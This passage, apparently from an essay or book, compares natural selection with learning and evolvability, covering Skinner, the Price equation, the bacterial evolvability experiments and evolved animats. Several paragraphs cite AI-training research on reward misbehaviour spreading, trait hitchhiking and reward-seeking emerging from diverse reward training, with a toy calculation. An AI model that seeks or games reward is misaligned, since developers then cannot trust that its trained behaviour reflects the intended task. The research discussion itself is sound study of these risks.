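But the pigeon gets only one of these results, and a run of pecks can take it far from the average. Suppose two keys give rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, and the pigeon is equally likely to peck either at first. Each peck at the worse key makes another more likely, raising the probability from 1/2 to 3/4, then to 7/8, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 29% chance that the pigeon will only ever peck the worse key. Smaller rewards make this less likely because each peck has less effect. A large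 population of plants avoids this risk because thousands of thick-downed plants are already growing alongside the others. In a very small population, though, the best variant can die out by accident.

### Skinner's selection by consequences

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, in his 1981 article *Selection by Consequences*, argued that in natural selection, learning from reward and the evolution of cultures, the consequences of past variations determine which ones continue. He thought this explanation could replace talk of purposes. On this view, a rat that seems to press a lever in order to get food does so because food followed its earlier presses, and we can explain its behaviour without mentioning a future meal.

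The derivation supports Skinner to some extent, because it produces a steady shift towards the better action without any term for a future reward. But the simple rule can't explain why real pigeons eventually stop pecking when all the keys stop giving rewards. Under the rule, the pigeon's probabilities would then stay the same forever, as the plants' shares would if all three varieties became equally fit.

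Dickinson's rats are a bigger problem for Skinner. After making the food unattractive, experimenters can test a rat without letting its presses produce any food. Under the simple rule, the rat should keep pressing as before, because only the rewards that followed earlier presses affect how likely it is to press now. A rat that immediately presses less must be using its knowledge that pressing produces this food. Selection by consequences therefore describes habits well, but some animals also learn what their actions lead to. A lineage of plants has nothing equivalent to this second kind of learning.

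Natural selection and learning from reward also differ in what determines success. Plants that escape the beetles leave more offspring, and nobody has to decide that this counts as success. Food rewards a rat only because the rat's nervous system evolved to respond to it. In artificial learning systems, people usually decide what to reward. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes AI training in which a system keeps the copies of a model whose actions earn rewards and drops the others. The paper summarises the rewards by how often each action earns one in each situation, without recording who judged the action or why. These frequencies are enough to predict what will spread, but they depend on who or what gives the rewards. Human judges might reward an agent for finishing a task only when finishing is appropriate, while an automated scorer that checks only for completion rewards finishing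 every time.

### Frank's force, metric and bias

The pigeon's rule is only one way to learn. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses the Price equation to put natural selection, Bayesian updating and most other learning algorithms in a single form:

Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is whatever is changing, such as a trait in a population or a setting in a computer program, and θ̄ is its average value. The force, f, is how much performance improves for each unit of change in θ. The metric, M, determines how far a given force moves the average. The bias, b, covers changes from other sources, and ξ is random noise that averages to zero.

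We can check this against the plants with 10, 20 and 30 hairs per square millimetre. If we divide fitness by its average of 1.1, each extra hair adds about 0.0091 to the result, and this amount is the force. The metric is the variance in the number of hairs, which is 66.7. Multiplying the force by the metric gives 0.606, which matches the increase from 20 to about 20.6 that we found before. If every offspring has one hair fewer than its parent, the bias is −1.

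Most learning programs have a single current setting instead of a population. Frank gets from a population to a single setting by imagining that the members become more and more alike. The slope across the population then becomes the slope at a single point, and the metric has to come from something other than variance. Suppose an engineer wants to find the best number of hairs, θ, for an artificial fruit skin, and knows that the damage is (30 − θ)². At 20 hairs, damage is falling by 20 units per extra hair. Gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, multiplies this slope by a fixed number. If that number is 0.1, the next setting is 22. Newton's method instead divides the slope by the curvature, meaning how fast the slope itself changes. The curvature here is 2, so the next setting is 30, which is the best one.

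| Method | Force | Metric | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Slope of fitness across the population | Variation in the population | Differences between parents and offspring |
| Gradient descent | Slope at the current setting | A fixed step size | None |
| Newton's method | Slope at the current setting | The inverse of the curvature | None |
| Polyak's method | Slope at the current setting | A fixed step size | Momentum from earlier steps |
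| Adam, a common way to train neural networks | Slope at the current setting | Step sizes adjusted using earlier slopes | Momentum from earlier steps |

Frank says his law is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. Like the Price equation, it fits any change, so it can't show that evolution learns. It is more useful for finding where methods differ. In biology, for example, natural processes set the metric, while in a learning program someone chooses it.

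One of his results is that, among all changes in the shares that are equally large by a standard measure, the Fisher-Rao length, selection makes the one that raises average performance most. This does not show that selection has a goal, because the result treats each variant's fitness as fixed during the step. In the prisoner's dilemma, every step towards universal defection is the most efficient one in this sense, yet it leaves the population worse off.

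### Slopes and blind trials

Gradient descent can find a direction of improvement without trying any alternatives. The engineer can use the formula to work out that more hairs would help, even if no skin with 21 hairs has ever existed. For a neural network with a million settings, one calculation can give all million slopes, whereas testing a small change to each setting separately would take a million trials. Selection needs no formula for performance, but it needs actual variants, some of which must do worse than others. If every plant in the field had 20 hairs, the variance would be zero and selection would leave the average at 20, although a plant with 21 hairs would do better.

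Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by reward, combines selection and learning. The system tries actions and uses gradients to adjust the settings that produced them, so one success can affect many other behaviours. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies whether a model learns to switch to another action after its own choice has failed. The model trained on several rules together, and a success on any of them strengthened the same internal mechanism. With too few successes, training only reinforced the model's existing habits. Above a threshold number of successes, the model learned to switch and did so across the rules.

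Separate variants don't help each other in this way. When a thick-downed plant does well, its offspring inherit the thick down, but its thin-downed neighbours stay as they are. Still, a reward for something that never happens has no effect in reward training, just as the reward for EQU had no effect in the Avida populations that never evolved it.

### Why traits spread during reward training

GRPO, a common method for training language models by reward, resembles selection more closely. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the training program makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. The program calculates this average, whereas nothing does so in natural selection.

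*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a replicator-type equation to forecast the results of this training. The equation predicts that the average reward will rise in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards within a group. In natural selection the rise depends on the variance, but GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the standard deviation, so the rise depends on the standard deviation instead. With a single constant fitted to one run, the predicted and actual gains had a correlation of 0.79 across 318 runs. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a particular misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards, using only measurements from the start of training.

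A trait can also spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulated learner whose reward depended only on the hidden quality of its actions. The experimenters gave some actions an additional trait and varied how strongly it correlated with quality. The trait became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it accompanied bad ones, and the Price equation closely matched these changes. In Sober's terms, there was selection for quality, and selection of the trait only because it accompanied quality.

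Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). They use it to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They want to identify which pressures spread harmful traits, so that developers can change the cause instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

The forum post *Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse training by reward makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A reward-seeking system reasons about what earns reward, instead of relying on behaviour that earns it without such reasoning. Whether a trained system comes to want reward is a separate question.

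A simplified calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose each training environment has its own trick that earns full reward there and nothing elsewhere, while one general strategy, such as working out what earns reward, earns full reward everywhere. Suppose also that the general strategy starts out 100,000 times rarer than each trick, and that a full course of training makes a rewarded strategy a million times more common relative to an unrewarded one. With a single environment, both earn the same reward, so the general strategy stays 100,000 times rarer. If the same amount of training is split evenly between two environments, each trick is rewarded for only half of it. The general strategy becomes 1,000 times more common relative to each trick, but is still 100 times rarer. With ten environments, each trick is rewarded for only a tenth of the training, and the factor rises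 to about 250,000, which makes the general strategy 2.5 times as common as each trick.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* behaves similarly. Reasoning about reward can start out rarer than other strategies and still dominate if training is varied enough. But a real training run contains a limited number of attempts. If none of them uses this general strategy, more environments will not help it spread unless they also lead to its first use.

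## How selection without foresight can prepare for the future

Natural selection can favour a variant only for its present effects, since the replicator equation has no term for the future. Yet organisms sometimes suit conditions that none of their ancestors experienced.

Preparing for the future doesn't require foresight. A child who has practised a few dozen sums can add two numbers she has never seen together, because the new sum follows the same rule as the old ones. Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that evolution can do something similar. Learning theory explains how small adjustments based on past experience can lead to good responses later. They think it may also explain the evolution of evolvability, an organism's capacity to produce heritable variation that turns out to be useful.

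### How development can store past environments

The mechanism depends on links between traits. Genes switch one another on and off as an organism develops, so one mutation may change several traits at once. Suppose an insect needs both wings and flight muscles in some environments and neither in others. A link that makes the muscles grow whenever the wings do would be useful in both kinds of environment. Selection can favour the link because it makes the insect develop more reliably into the form that currently does best.

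But the link also changes what later mutations do. Without the link, an insect needs two mutations to lose both traits. If each occurs once in 10,000 births, they occur together about once in 100 million births. With the link, a single mutation can remove both traits. Mutations still occur without regard to what the insects need, but they now more often produce combinations of traits that did well before.

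*Evolutionary Connectionism* compares this to correlation learning in neural networks, in which a connection grows stronger when the units it joins tend to be active together. Here the record of the past is stored in each organism's wiring, rather than in each type's share of the population, as it was in the match between selection and Bayes's rule. A population can therefore keep the record even when all its members are alike.

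### Learning a family of insects

In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated this process with a network of genes that regulate one another. The network turned an embryo's initial gene activity into an adult pattern, which the researchers drew as an insect with four body parts. Four on-off features coded for each part, but only two of their 16 settings were ever useful. For one part, these two settings gave front wings or no front wings. Eight combinations of parts formed a family, each the ideal insect for one environment. The population evolved in only three of these environments, which alternated. The researchers then checked whether its development could also produce the insects suited to the other five.

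The simulation represented the whole population with a single genotype and accepted only mutations that raised fitness in the current environment. It therefore did not reward later flexibility or let more adaptable lineages compete with less adaptable ones.

| Conditions during evolution | What development came to produce |
|---|---|
| Environment changes every 2 generations | One compromise insect, ideal for none of the three environments |
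| Every 4 million generations | Only the insect for the first environment |
| Every 2 million | The insects for the first two |
| Every 40,000 | All three, and less often three new members of the family |
| Every 20,000, with random noise in the targets | Mostly the past insects, but new ones more often than without noise |
| Every 20,000, with a cost on strong links | Much the same as with noise |
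| Every 20,000, with a cost that favours fewer links | All eight insects |

No rate of environmental change alone produced the whole family. When the environment changed every 20,000 generations, without noise or costs, development matched the three past environments increasingly well, but its match with the whole family improved at first and then got worse. In machine learning this is called over-fitting, which happens when a system learns accidental details of its examples at the expense of the rule behind them.

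Such accidents were unavoidable with three examples. Because three is odd, two body parts can't be in the same state in exactly half of the environments. Every pair of parts therefore seems related, and a link between them helps in at least two of the three environments, even though the parts vary independently across the whole family. The four features within a part, by contrast, go together in all eight environments.

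A penalty on links can separate the two cases. Kouvaris and colleagues tried one penalty that grew with the square of a link's strength, so weak links were barely penalised and could remain. Their other penalty grew in proportion to strength, so it outweighed the benefit of a link that helped only a little. With this second penalty, development produced even an insect that it hadn't produced with noise or the squared penalty. Such penalties are realistic, since a cell has to make the proteins that regulate its genes. But when the penalty was nearly twice the best value, the network learned nothing.

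To test whether this helps in practice, Kouvaris and colleagues held each evolved network fixed and let only the embryo's initial gene activity evolve towards each of the eight insects, for up to 2,500 generations. Networks that had evolved with noise or costs reached these targets faster. Those that had evolved without the cost on the number of links could reach only seven of the eight, so what a network retains from past selection can also prevent useful adaptations.

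The family of environments also suited the method. Each environment combined independent parts in a different way, and a preference for few links works well when the world is made of independent parts. If a new environment required half of one part's features and half of another's, the evolved links would probably slow adaptation.

### Bacteria that had to keep changing

Simulations can show that such a process is possible, but Wagner (2022) noted that there was little experimental evidence on whether selection favours evolvability itself. *Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reported a three-year experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In an unshaken tube of broth, some mutants overproduce cellulose and form a mat at the surface. The mat favours mutants that live in it without making cellulose. These use up the oxygen in the liquid,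 which favours mat-formers again.

The researchers started a tube with mat-forming cells, waited six days and spread a sample on a plate to look for the other type. If they found it, they used a single colony of it to start a new tube, waited three days and looked for mat-formers. Each tube began with only one type, so the other had to arise by a new mutation.

The experiment had four populations of eight lineages each. When a lineage failed to produce the required type, the researchers replaced it with a copy of a randomly chosen surviving lineage. Without these replacements, all four populations would have died out early.

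| Population | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A | A DNA-repair gene broke, and the general mutation rate rose 300-fold |
| B | One site became highly mutable, while the general mutation rate stayed the same |
| C | Another DNA-repair gene broke, and the general mutation rate rose 350-fold |
| D | Every lineage failed at the 48th switch |

Population B made 80 switches before the researchers stopped the experiment. They identified 548 mutations in 84 genes, so there were many ways to turn cellulose on or off. But a single regulatory gene came to dominate, accounting for 306 of the 520 switches they traced. In 186 of those, the cell had gained or lost copies of a seven-letter stretch of DNA, GGTGCCC.

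The gene's protein breaks down a signalling molecule that turns on cellulose production. Cells translate a gene into protein three letters at a time, so an extra copy of the seven-letter repeat shifts everything after it out of step and ruins the protein. The signal then builds up and the cell forms a mat. Losing the extra copy repairs the gene. Gaining two more also repairs it, because three extra copies add 21 letters, a multiple of three. Cells tend to add or drop repeats when they copy their DNA, and more repeats make this more likely. This kind of damage is therefore easy to repair, unlike the loss of a large piece of the gene.

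The site evolved in steps. Before the repeats took over, the gene and the DNA just ahead of it had acquired 24 mutations, each of which switched the cells from one type to the other. Some damaged the protein, and others compensated by making the cell transcribe the gene (copy it into RNA) more often. By the end, cells were transcribing the gene 30 times as much as their ancestor had, and transcription makes DNA more prone to error. In the line that took over, the rate of slips had tripled before there was any extra copy of the repeated sequence. One extra copy raised the rate another 150-fold, and with five it was more than 10,000 times the ancestral rate.

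Cells with the first extra copy were about five times as likely to survive the next switch as cells with any other mutation, though the margin of error runs from about two to thirteen times. As switching through the repeats spread, the share of lineages that failed at each switch fell from 26% to 10%. If those rates held at every switch, a lineage's chance of surviving ten switches would rise from 5% to 35%.

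By helping cells switch early, the repeats also gave them more time to acquire other mutations before the six days were up. In that stage, extra mutations accompanied 19 of 91 switches made through the repeats, but only 10 of 167 switches made in other ways. At least some of these extra mutations were useful, and two together raised the fitness of mat-formers by about 40%.

### Why the bacteria needed no foresight

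A follow-up experiment by Barnett and colleagues shows most clearly how this happened. They started 32 lineages from a mat-forming strain with one extra copy, made the populations 30 times smaller and allowed only 24 hours for each switch. Most lineages made the first switch by losing the extra copy, and all of these failed the next day. Lineages that made the same switch by gaining copies survived and multiplied. After ten switches, the surviving lineages had eight extra copies on average, and some had as many as 16.

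On the first day, losing a copy and gaining copies produced the same type of cell, so selection for that type couldn't favour one over the other. The difference showed a day later, when the researchers replaced the lineages that had failed. Selection therefore worked on two timescales. Within a tube it favoured cells that grew well there, and between tubes it favoured lineages whose past mutations had left them able to change again. Both kinds of selection acted on past success, and the result suited the next switch only because that switch was like the earlier ones.

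The slips also did not occur in response to a need. When the researchers left colonies with five extra copies on a plate for 72 hours, visible patches of mutants appeared, although nothing required a switch. In the Max Planck Society's *Adaptation with foresight*, Rainey says that evolution can gain "what appears to be 'foresight'". The foresight is only apparent, because a site that switches between two types of cell would have been little help if the experimenters had started to require a third.

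*Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* calls this the first real-time demonstration that selection can favour genetic features that make a lineage more adaptable. That seems fair, but the experimenters set up the competition between lineages, and only one population in four evolved the mutable site. Barnett and colleagues accept that such strict selection is probably rare in nature. They suggest disease-causing bacteria as the most likely exception, because these repeatedly face an immune system that kills most of them. Their genomes also contain many such sites.

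Evolvability can also increase as a by-product. The same review describes an experiment in which strong selection on a yellow fluorescent protein produced variants that folded better and so tolerated mutations better. When the experimenters began selecting for a different colour, these variants evolved the new colour faster. Good folding had been useful from the start, so the increase in evolvability here doesn't require lineages to compete over how well they adapt.

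### Targets that selection cannot reach efficiently

Selection can make progress only if partial success raises fitness. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant turned this into a theory of which targets selection can reach with realistic resources. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, imagines an organism that faces n conditions, each present or absent. For each combination, it is best either to act or not to act. The organism gains a point for the right response and loses one for the wrong response, so its average score lies between −1 and 1:

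Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

Here x is a combination of conditions, D(x) is how often it occurs, f(x) is the best response and r(x) is the organism's response. Both responses are +1 for acting and −1 for not acting. In each generation, mutation supplies a limited number of variants. Selection keeps one that scores measurably better or, if there is none, one that scores about the same. Valiant calls a class of targets evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any target in the class, from any starting point, without resources that grow exponentially with n. The number of variants tested could grow like n², for example, but not like 2ⁿ.

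Suppose the conditions are independent and each is present half the time, and the organism should act only when conditions 1 and 4 are both present. If it always acts, it scores −0.5. If it acts whenever condition 1 is present, it scores 0.5, and also requiring condition 4 raises the score to 1. Mutations that add, drop or swap one condition are enough to reach this target, and with 20 conditions there are only a few hundred possible mutations at each step. Even a mutation that makes the organism act on an irrelevant condition can help. If an organism that always acts starts acting only when condition 2 is present, its score rises to 0, and a later mutation can swap condition 2 for condition 1. Valiant proved that targets of this kind, which require several conditions to be present together, are evolvable when all combinations are equally common.

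Parity targets, by contrast, require the organism to act only when an odd number of a particular set of conditions are present. If the set contains ten conditions, a rule that ignores just one of them scores exactly zero, because the ignored condition reverses the right answer half the time. A rule that uses nine of the ten is therefore no fitter than one that uses none, so selection can't favour it. With 20 conditions to choose from, there are about a million possible sets, and each further condition doubles the number. Valiant uses an earlier theorem by Michael Kearns to show that parity targets aren't evolvable, however the organism encodes its responses.

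Parity can still be learned by examining individual cases. Each case gives an equation about which conditions matter, and about 20 independent equations are enough to solve for 20 conditions. Selection in Valiant's model depends only on the total score, which leaves out the individual results. The gap between selection and learning is even wider if a target must be reachable no matter how often each combination of conditions occurs. Kanade (2011) reports Vitaly Feldman's finding that, under this requirement, even targets that need several conditions to be met at once aren't evolvable.

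These limits apply to what selection can do dependably, so they don't exclude a lucky mutation or a parity rule with only a few conditions. Extra rewards can also change the problem. In Avida, populations evolved EQU, a small parity problem that compares two bits, when simpler functions were rewarded too. Valiant thinks evolution as a whole works through a series of stages, each with a target that is reachable because of the environment and what earlier stages happened to produce. He admits that parity targets may look biologically unnatural, and replies that his theory predicts this. Their unnatural appearance is weak evidence for the theory, though, because organisms may simply have had little use for parity.

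Parity also limits what links between traits can store. Suppose the best bodies always have an odd number of three particular traits. Across the four possible combinations, no two of these traits are correlated, so a network that records only correlations between pairs of traits could not store the rule.

### Adaptation without selection

In Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, selection determined which links changed. In *Evolution by natural induction*, Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025) argue that links can also change usefully without selection. They reject the usual assumption that only natural selection can produce adaptation in evolution. Natural induction, as they call it, occurs when a network's links give way slightly under stress and something occasionally disturbs the network. They suggest that gene networks, metabolism and ecosystems can meet these conditions.

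The main evidence comes from simulations by Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Induction*, of weights joined by springs. After a disturbance, the weights settle into an arrangement that no small movement can improve, though a very different arrangement might leave the springs less strained. Real springs aren't perfectly elastic. One that stays stretched slowly gets longer, and one that stays compressed slowly gets shorter:

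dl/dt = (k/γ)(r − l)

Here l is the spring's natural length, r is its current length, k is its stiffness and γ is its resistance to lasting change. Each spring responds only to its own strain, and the equation contains no measure of how well the whole network is doing.

In a network of 15 weights, the researchers let the springs yield while the weights rested in one arbitrary arrangement. Afterwards, more than 98% of random starting positions led back to that arrangement, so the springs had stored something like a memory. The researchers then repeatedly disturbed a network of 300 weights, letting the springs yield a little each time the weights came to rest. The network settled into fewer and fewer arrangements. To judge how good these arrangements were, the researchers transferred them to a copy of the original springs, let the weights settle again and measured the energy stored in the springs.

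In eight of ten runs, the final energy was more than three standard deviations below the original network's average. The median was 3.4 standard deviations below, a result the original network would match about once in 3,000 tries if its energies followed a bell curve. The researchers got similar results when stiff, unyielding springs defined the problem and weaker, yielding springs helped to solve it. They also tried a standard computer science problem, dividing a network into two groups to cut as many links as possible. Eight of ten runs beat the average by more than four standard deviations.

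Buckley and colleagues offer two reasons for the improvement. The first is that the weights tend to settle into low-strain arrangements from more starting positions, so the network rests in them more often and the springs yield towards them. This explains why the network returns to good arrangements, but not why it finds better ones than any it has visited. The second reason is generalisation. Good arrangements have similar relations between pairs of weights, and springs that have stored those relations can guide the weights into new combinations of them. Ashby's homeostat rewired itself at random, whereas each spring in this network changes in the direction that relieves its own strain.

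Someone could match these results by restarting the original network several thousand times and keeping the best arrangement. But that would require a way to compare the arrangements and select the best, which the yielding springs don't need.

It is less clear that the result should be called "adaptation". Buckley and colleagues define adaptation as solving problems better with experience, and deliberately leave survival and reproduction out of the definition. The problem their springs solve is reducing strain. That benefits a living thing only if the strain in its networks corresponds to something that harms it, and a chemical network could presumably relax into a state that kills the cell. The problem also suited the springs, because both the problem and the network's memory consisted of relations between pairs. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it's easy to construct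 problems natural induction can't solve. The disturbances also have to be frequent enough for the network to visit many arrangements, but rare enough for it to settle between them.

Whether natural induction lies outside selection depends partly on how broadly we define selection. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, requires only that a thing's features vary randomly, that some of its states last longer than others, and that the variation is too slow to destroy what has accumulated. He doesn't require a population or reproduction, and he counts neural networks as an example, so it is harder to exclude a network of springs. The network's arrangements also resemble competing variants, because each visit to one makes it more likely to recur and others less likely. But the springs yield in a definite direction instead of trying random changes and keeping the ones that work.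 This is how the network reaches arrangements that it has never visited and so could not have retained. Natural induction therefore seems different enough from selection to need its own name.

Selection and natural induction can also work together. Buckley and colleagues suggest that when selection acts on a network of genes, as in Kouvaris and colleagues' simulation, natural induction may produce the useful generalisation. That claim is too strong for the simulation, where a link changed only if a random mutation raised fitness, although the network's structure did determine what the changes led to. Watson and colleagues propose instead that natural induction produces some adaptations and selection preserves them. These adaptations need preserving because whatever an organism's networks have learned by yielding is lost when it dies, unless its offspring inherit it. To confirm the proposal,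 biologists would need to find a useful trait that arose as a living network yielded, before any inherited variant for it had spread.

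## How selection produces goal-seekers with goals of their own

Selection has no goals, but some of the organisms it produces do. If a rat presses a lever less often after the food it delivers has become unattractive, the rat must have some internal record of what the lever produces. Most organisms survive without such records, which take time to build and nerve cells to store, so selection should favour having them only under particular conditions.

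### When fixed responses are enough

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), Godfrey-Smith argued that the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with a complex environment, meaning one with many different states that call for different behaviour. If the environment is always the same in the ways that matter, an organism gains nothing by checking it.

Even a simple choice shows how this works. Some sea mosses, which are colonies of tiny animals, grow spines when they detect a chemical from the sea slugs that eat them. Suppose that in a season with slugs, a colony with spines leaves six more offspring than one without, and that in a season without slugs it leaves two fewer because spines slow its growth. If slugs come in 30% of seasons, a colony that always grows spines does better on average than one that never does. We can then ask whether responding to the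 chemical would do better still:

| Seasons with slugs | How often the chemical signal is right | Average gain over always growing spines |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 1.08 offspring |
| 30% | 55% | −0.04 |
| 95% | 90% | −0.48 |

In the first row, the responsive colony loses 0.3 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.18 offspring, by missing some slugs, and gains 0.7 × 0.9 × 2, or 1.26, by not growing useless spines. In the second row, the signal is too unreliable to follow. In the third, it is reliable, but slugs are so common that a colony does better by ignoring it. A flexible response is therefore better only when the environment varies, the signal is reliable, and the gain in offspring exceeds any loss from detecting the chemical.

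A colony that responds to a chemical has only a switch, and nothing in it needs to represent safety from slugs. Representing a goal becomes worthwhile when an animal would otherwise need too many switches. Suppose an animal knows 50 places and can be hungry, thirsty, cold or frightened. It would need 200 separate responses to cover every combination of place and need. If it instead learns a map of what is where, and has an internal signal for its current need, it can work out what to do when the need arises. When the stream dries up, it has to change one entry in its map instead of its response to thirst in all 50 places.

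Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, make a similar distinction. When an environment has changed in the same way many times, selection can supply ready-made feedback, such as sweating in the heat, but individuals have to learn to deal with changes the species has never met. An animal that learns comes to expect a certain result from an action, and it can find out by trying that it was wrong. Bickhard and Campbell treat this ability to discover error as the basis of all representation. A sea-moss colony can grow spines in a season without slugs, but it can't discover that this was a mistake.

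Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, list what an animal with this kind of learning can do. It can tell apart new combinations of features, such as apples that differ in colour, texture and smell. It can treat the same thing as good in one situation and bad in another, connect two events with a gap between them, and use what it has learned to learn more. They argue that such an animal represents the results of its actions as goals. They also think that this kind of learning is a sign of consciousness, but we can accept that the animal has represented goals without accepting this much more contentious claim.

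In practice, biologists have to judge from behaviour whether an animal has goals of its own. Okasha describes the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing when a predator comes near its young. It adjusts this display to the predator's position and movements, and the ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that it wants to lead the intruder away. By contrast, a worker honeybee eats eggs laid by other workers, which helps the queen's offspring, but its behaviour is too rigid and its nervous system too simple for us to think it wants that result. When biologists say that the bee "wants" the queen's young to survive, they are describing why the behaviour evolved.

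### Campbell's stand-ins for selection

An animal that learns must be able to tell good results from bad ones, and it can't use its own survival as the test. Bickhard and Campbell explain why with a candle flame. A flame keeps itself going by staying hot enough to burn, but it can't change what it does when the wax runs low. A flame that could move to new fuel would need some signal of the shortage before it went out, because afterwards there would be no flame left to move.

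The psychologist Donald Campbell called such signals vicarious selectors, because they do some of the sorting that death would otherwise do. A child who touches a hot pan stops doing so because it hurts, long before the habit could kill her. The preface to Campbell (1997), *From Evolutionary Epistemology Via Selection Theory to a Sociology of Scientific Validity*, quotes Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who describe the rules of learning as selecting behaviour "on behalf of natural selection". Selection shaped which sensations reward or punish an animal, and these sensations determine which actions it repeats.

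Campbell also claimed that these shortcuts contain knowledge about the environment that earlier selection gathered blindly. A newborn baby has never eaten anything poisonous, but Rogers and Blundell (1991), in *Mechanisms of diet selection*, report that newborns' faces show acceptance of sweet tastes and rejection of bitter ones. He further claimed that each shortcut involves blind variation and selection of its own. An animal looking for a way through a thicket still tries one route after another, but with its eyes instead of its body. Heylighen (1993) adds that new selectors can emerge above existing ones, producing intelligence with several levels.

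Near the end of his life, Campbell narrowed his definition of knowledge. He had once included any adaptive feature of a body, but he now reserved the word for the stand-in processes, such as vision and trial-and-error learning. The same distinction is useful for goals. Pain protects an animal by changing what the animal does next, whereas thick down protects a fruit from beetles without responding to anything.

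Stand-ins can also differ usefully from the bodily states they stand for. Jablonka and Ginsburg cite Derek Denton's observation that an animal's thirst goes away many minutes before drinking has restored its salt balance. An antelope that stayed thirsty until then would spend much longer at a water hole full of predators. Similarly, a badly injured animal may feel no pain while fleeing in fear. In both cases, a signal that doesn't match the body's current condition leads to better behaviour than an accurate one would.

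*The Organization of Knowledge* (2022), a direct reply to Campbell's theory, objects that he didn't explain what makes something a stand-in, and argues that the answer lies in how the stand-in regulates behaviour and the animal's internal state. The objection is a good one. An animal's heartbeat may correlate with danger as closely as its fear does, but that doesn't make the heartbeat a selector. Fear is a selector because it changes which actions the animal takes and which it later repeats. So to find an organism's goals, we have to look at what its internal states do as well as what they correlate with.

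### A tale of two animats

Knowing everything about a creature's internal workings may not settle whether it has a goal. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) examined simulated creatures, or animats, that had evolved to catch falling blocks one square wide and avoid those three squares wide. Each animat stayed at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 36 high. Blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right, and the animat could move one square sideways at each step. It earned a point of fitness for each narrow block it caught and each wide block it avoided.

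An animat's brain was a small network of on-off elements, with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them. A sensor turned on when a block was above it, however far up. The animat's genes determined the connections and the rule that each element followed. The first animats had no connections, and later generations evolved them through random mutation and selection.

Albantakis reports on 50 separate populations that evolved for 60,000 generations. In 13 of them, animats correctly caught or avoided every block. Some seemed to work out a block's size and direction and then follow it or move away, but not all fit that description. Six of the 13 populations had evolved brains with feedback, in which elements affected one another in both directions, while in the rest signals travelled only one way.

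She compares a one-way brain with a feedback brain. Both had perfect scores and behaved very similarly. The rule "the animat tries to catch small blocks and avoid large ones" predicts the results exactly for both. But the experimenters used this same rule to score the animats, so its success may reflect only the scoring.

One way to check is to measure how much a brain represents its environment:

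R = H(E : M | S)

E, M and S are the states of the environment, the brain's hidden and motor elements, and its sensors. R is the information that E and M share, excluding what the sensors already show. R is zero for a camera, because it only copies what is in front of it. In a similar task, R rose on average as animats evolved, but even animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits. Answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, such as whether a block is large or small, takes a full bit.

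Albantakis doesn't think a higher score would show that an animat had a goal either. The experimenter chooses which features of the environment to include in E, and a brain can contain information that it never uses. She looks instead at how the elements constrain one another. For example, an AND gate turns on only when both its inputs are on, so finding it on rules out three of the four possible earlier states of its inputs, while finding it off rules out only one.

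Albantakis then applies integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that measures how far the parts of a system constrain one another as a whole. Its measure, Φ, is above zero only if every part affects other parts and other parts affect it. A one-way brain always has a Φ of zero, and she describes it as a cascade of switches with no natural boundary. In the feedback brain, the two hidden elements form a unit with its own boundary. She argues that a goal can matter to a system itself only if the system is such a unit. But she doesn't claim that the feedback animats had goals. Their hidden elements could at best register something like "same" or "different", and she says the reason the animats seem to act on intentions "lies within ourselves, not within the animats".

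The comparison shows that systems selected by the same criterion can perform equally well with different internal structures. This result doesn't depend on integrated information theory, and it means we can't infer what a selected system contains from the rule that selected it. The claim about goals is weaker. In a simple thermostat, the dial setting affects the heating, but nothing in the thermostat affects the setting. The setting therefore lies outside any integrated unit, yet it is the clearest case of a stored target we have considered. Integration may matter for whether a system has experiences, but it doesn't seem to be what makes something a represented goal.

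When the task got harder, brains with more feedback evolved. In one version, the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, which required more memory. Albantakis notes that a one-way network with enough elements could solve any such task, but a network with feedback needs fewer. This fits Godfrey-Smith's argument, since a more complex environment favoured more complex internal organisation, although that organisation fell well short of a represented goal.

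### Why the inner goal differs from the criterion

The animats' task had only one criterion, and the meaning of the blocks never changed. In nature, organisms often track something other than the benefit that selection favoured. Wright's plankton, for example, track light, but they probably benefit by avoiding predators. Light and the risk of being eaten usually go together, because predators that hunt by sight need light. In a tank with no predators, the plankton would still move away from a lamp.

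Okasha adds a condition that Wright overlooked. A behaviour's goal is clearly distinct from its function only when reaching the goal accompanies the benefit without causing it. If reaching the goal causes the benefit, reaching it is useful too and can also count as the behaviour's function. The plankton meet the condition because constant light doesn't drive predators away.

The human taste for sugar works in the same way. Sweetness doesn't provide energy, but for most of human history sweet foods usually did. Artificial sweeteners provide little or no energy, yet people still enjoy them. The general reason, according to *Evolution Within the Body*, is that natural selection adapts organisms to past environments and can't guarantee that they will suit the present one. The taste for sugar doesn't fully explain what people eat, though. Rogers and Blundell point out that omnivores may rely more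 on what they learn about foods than on inborn preferences.

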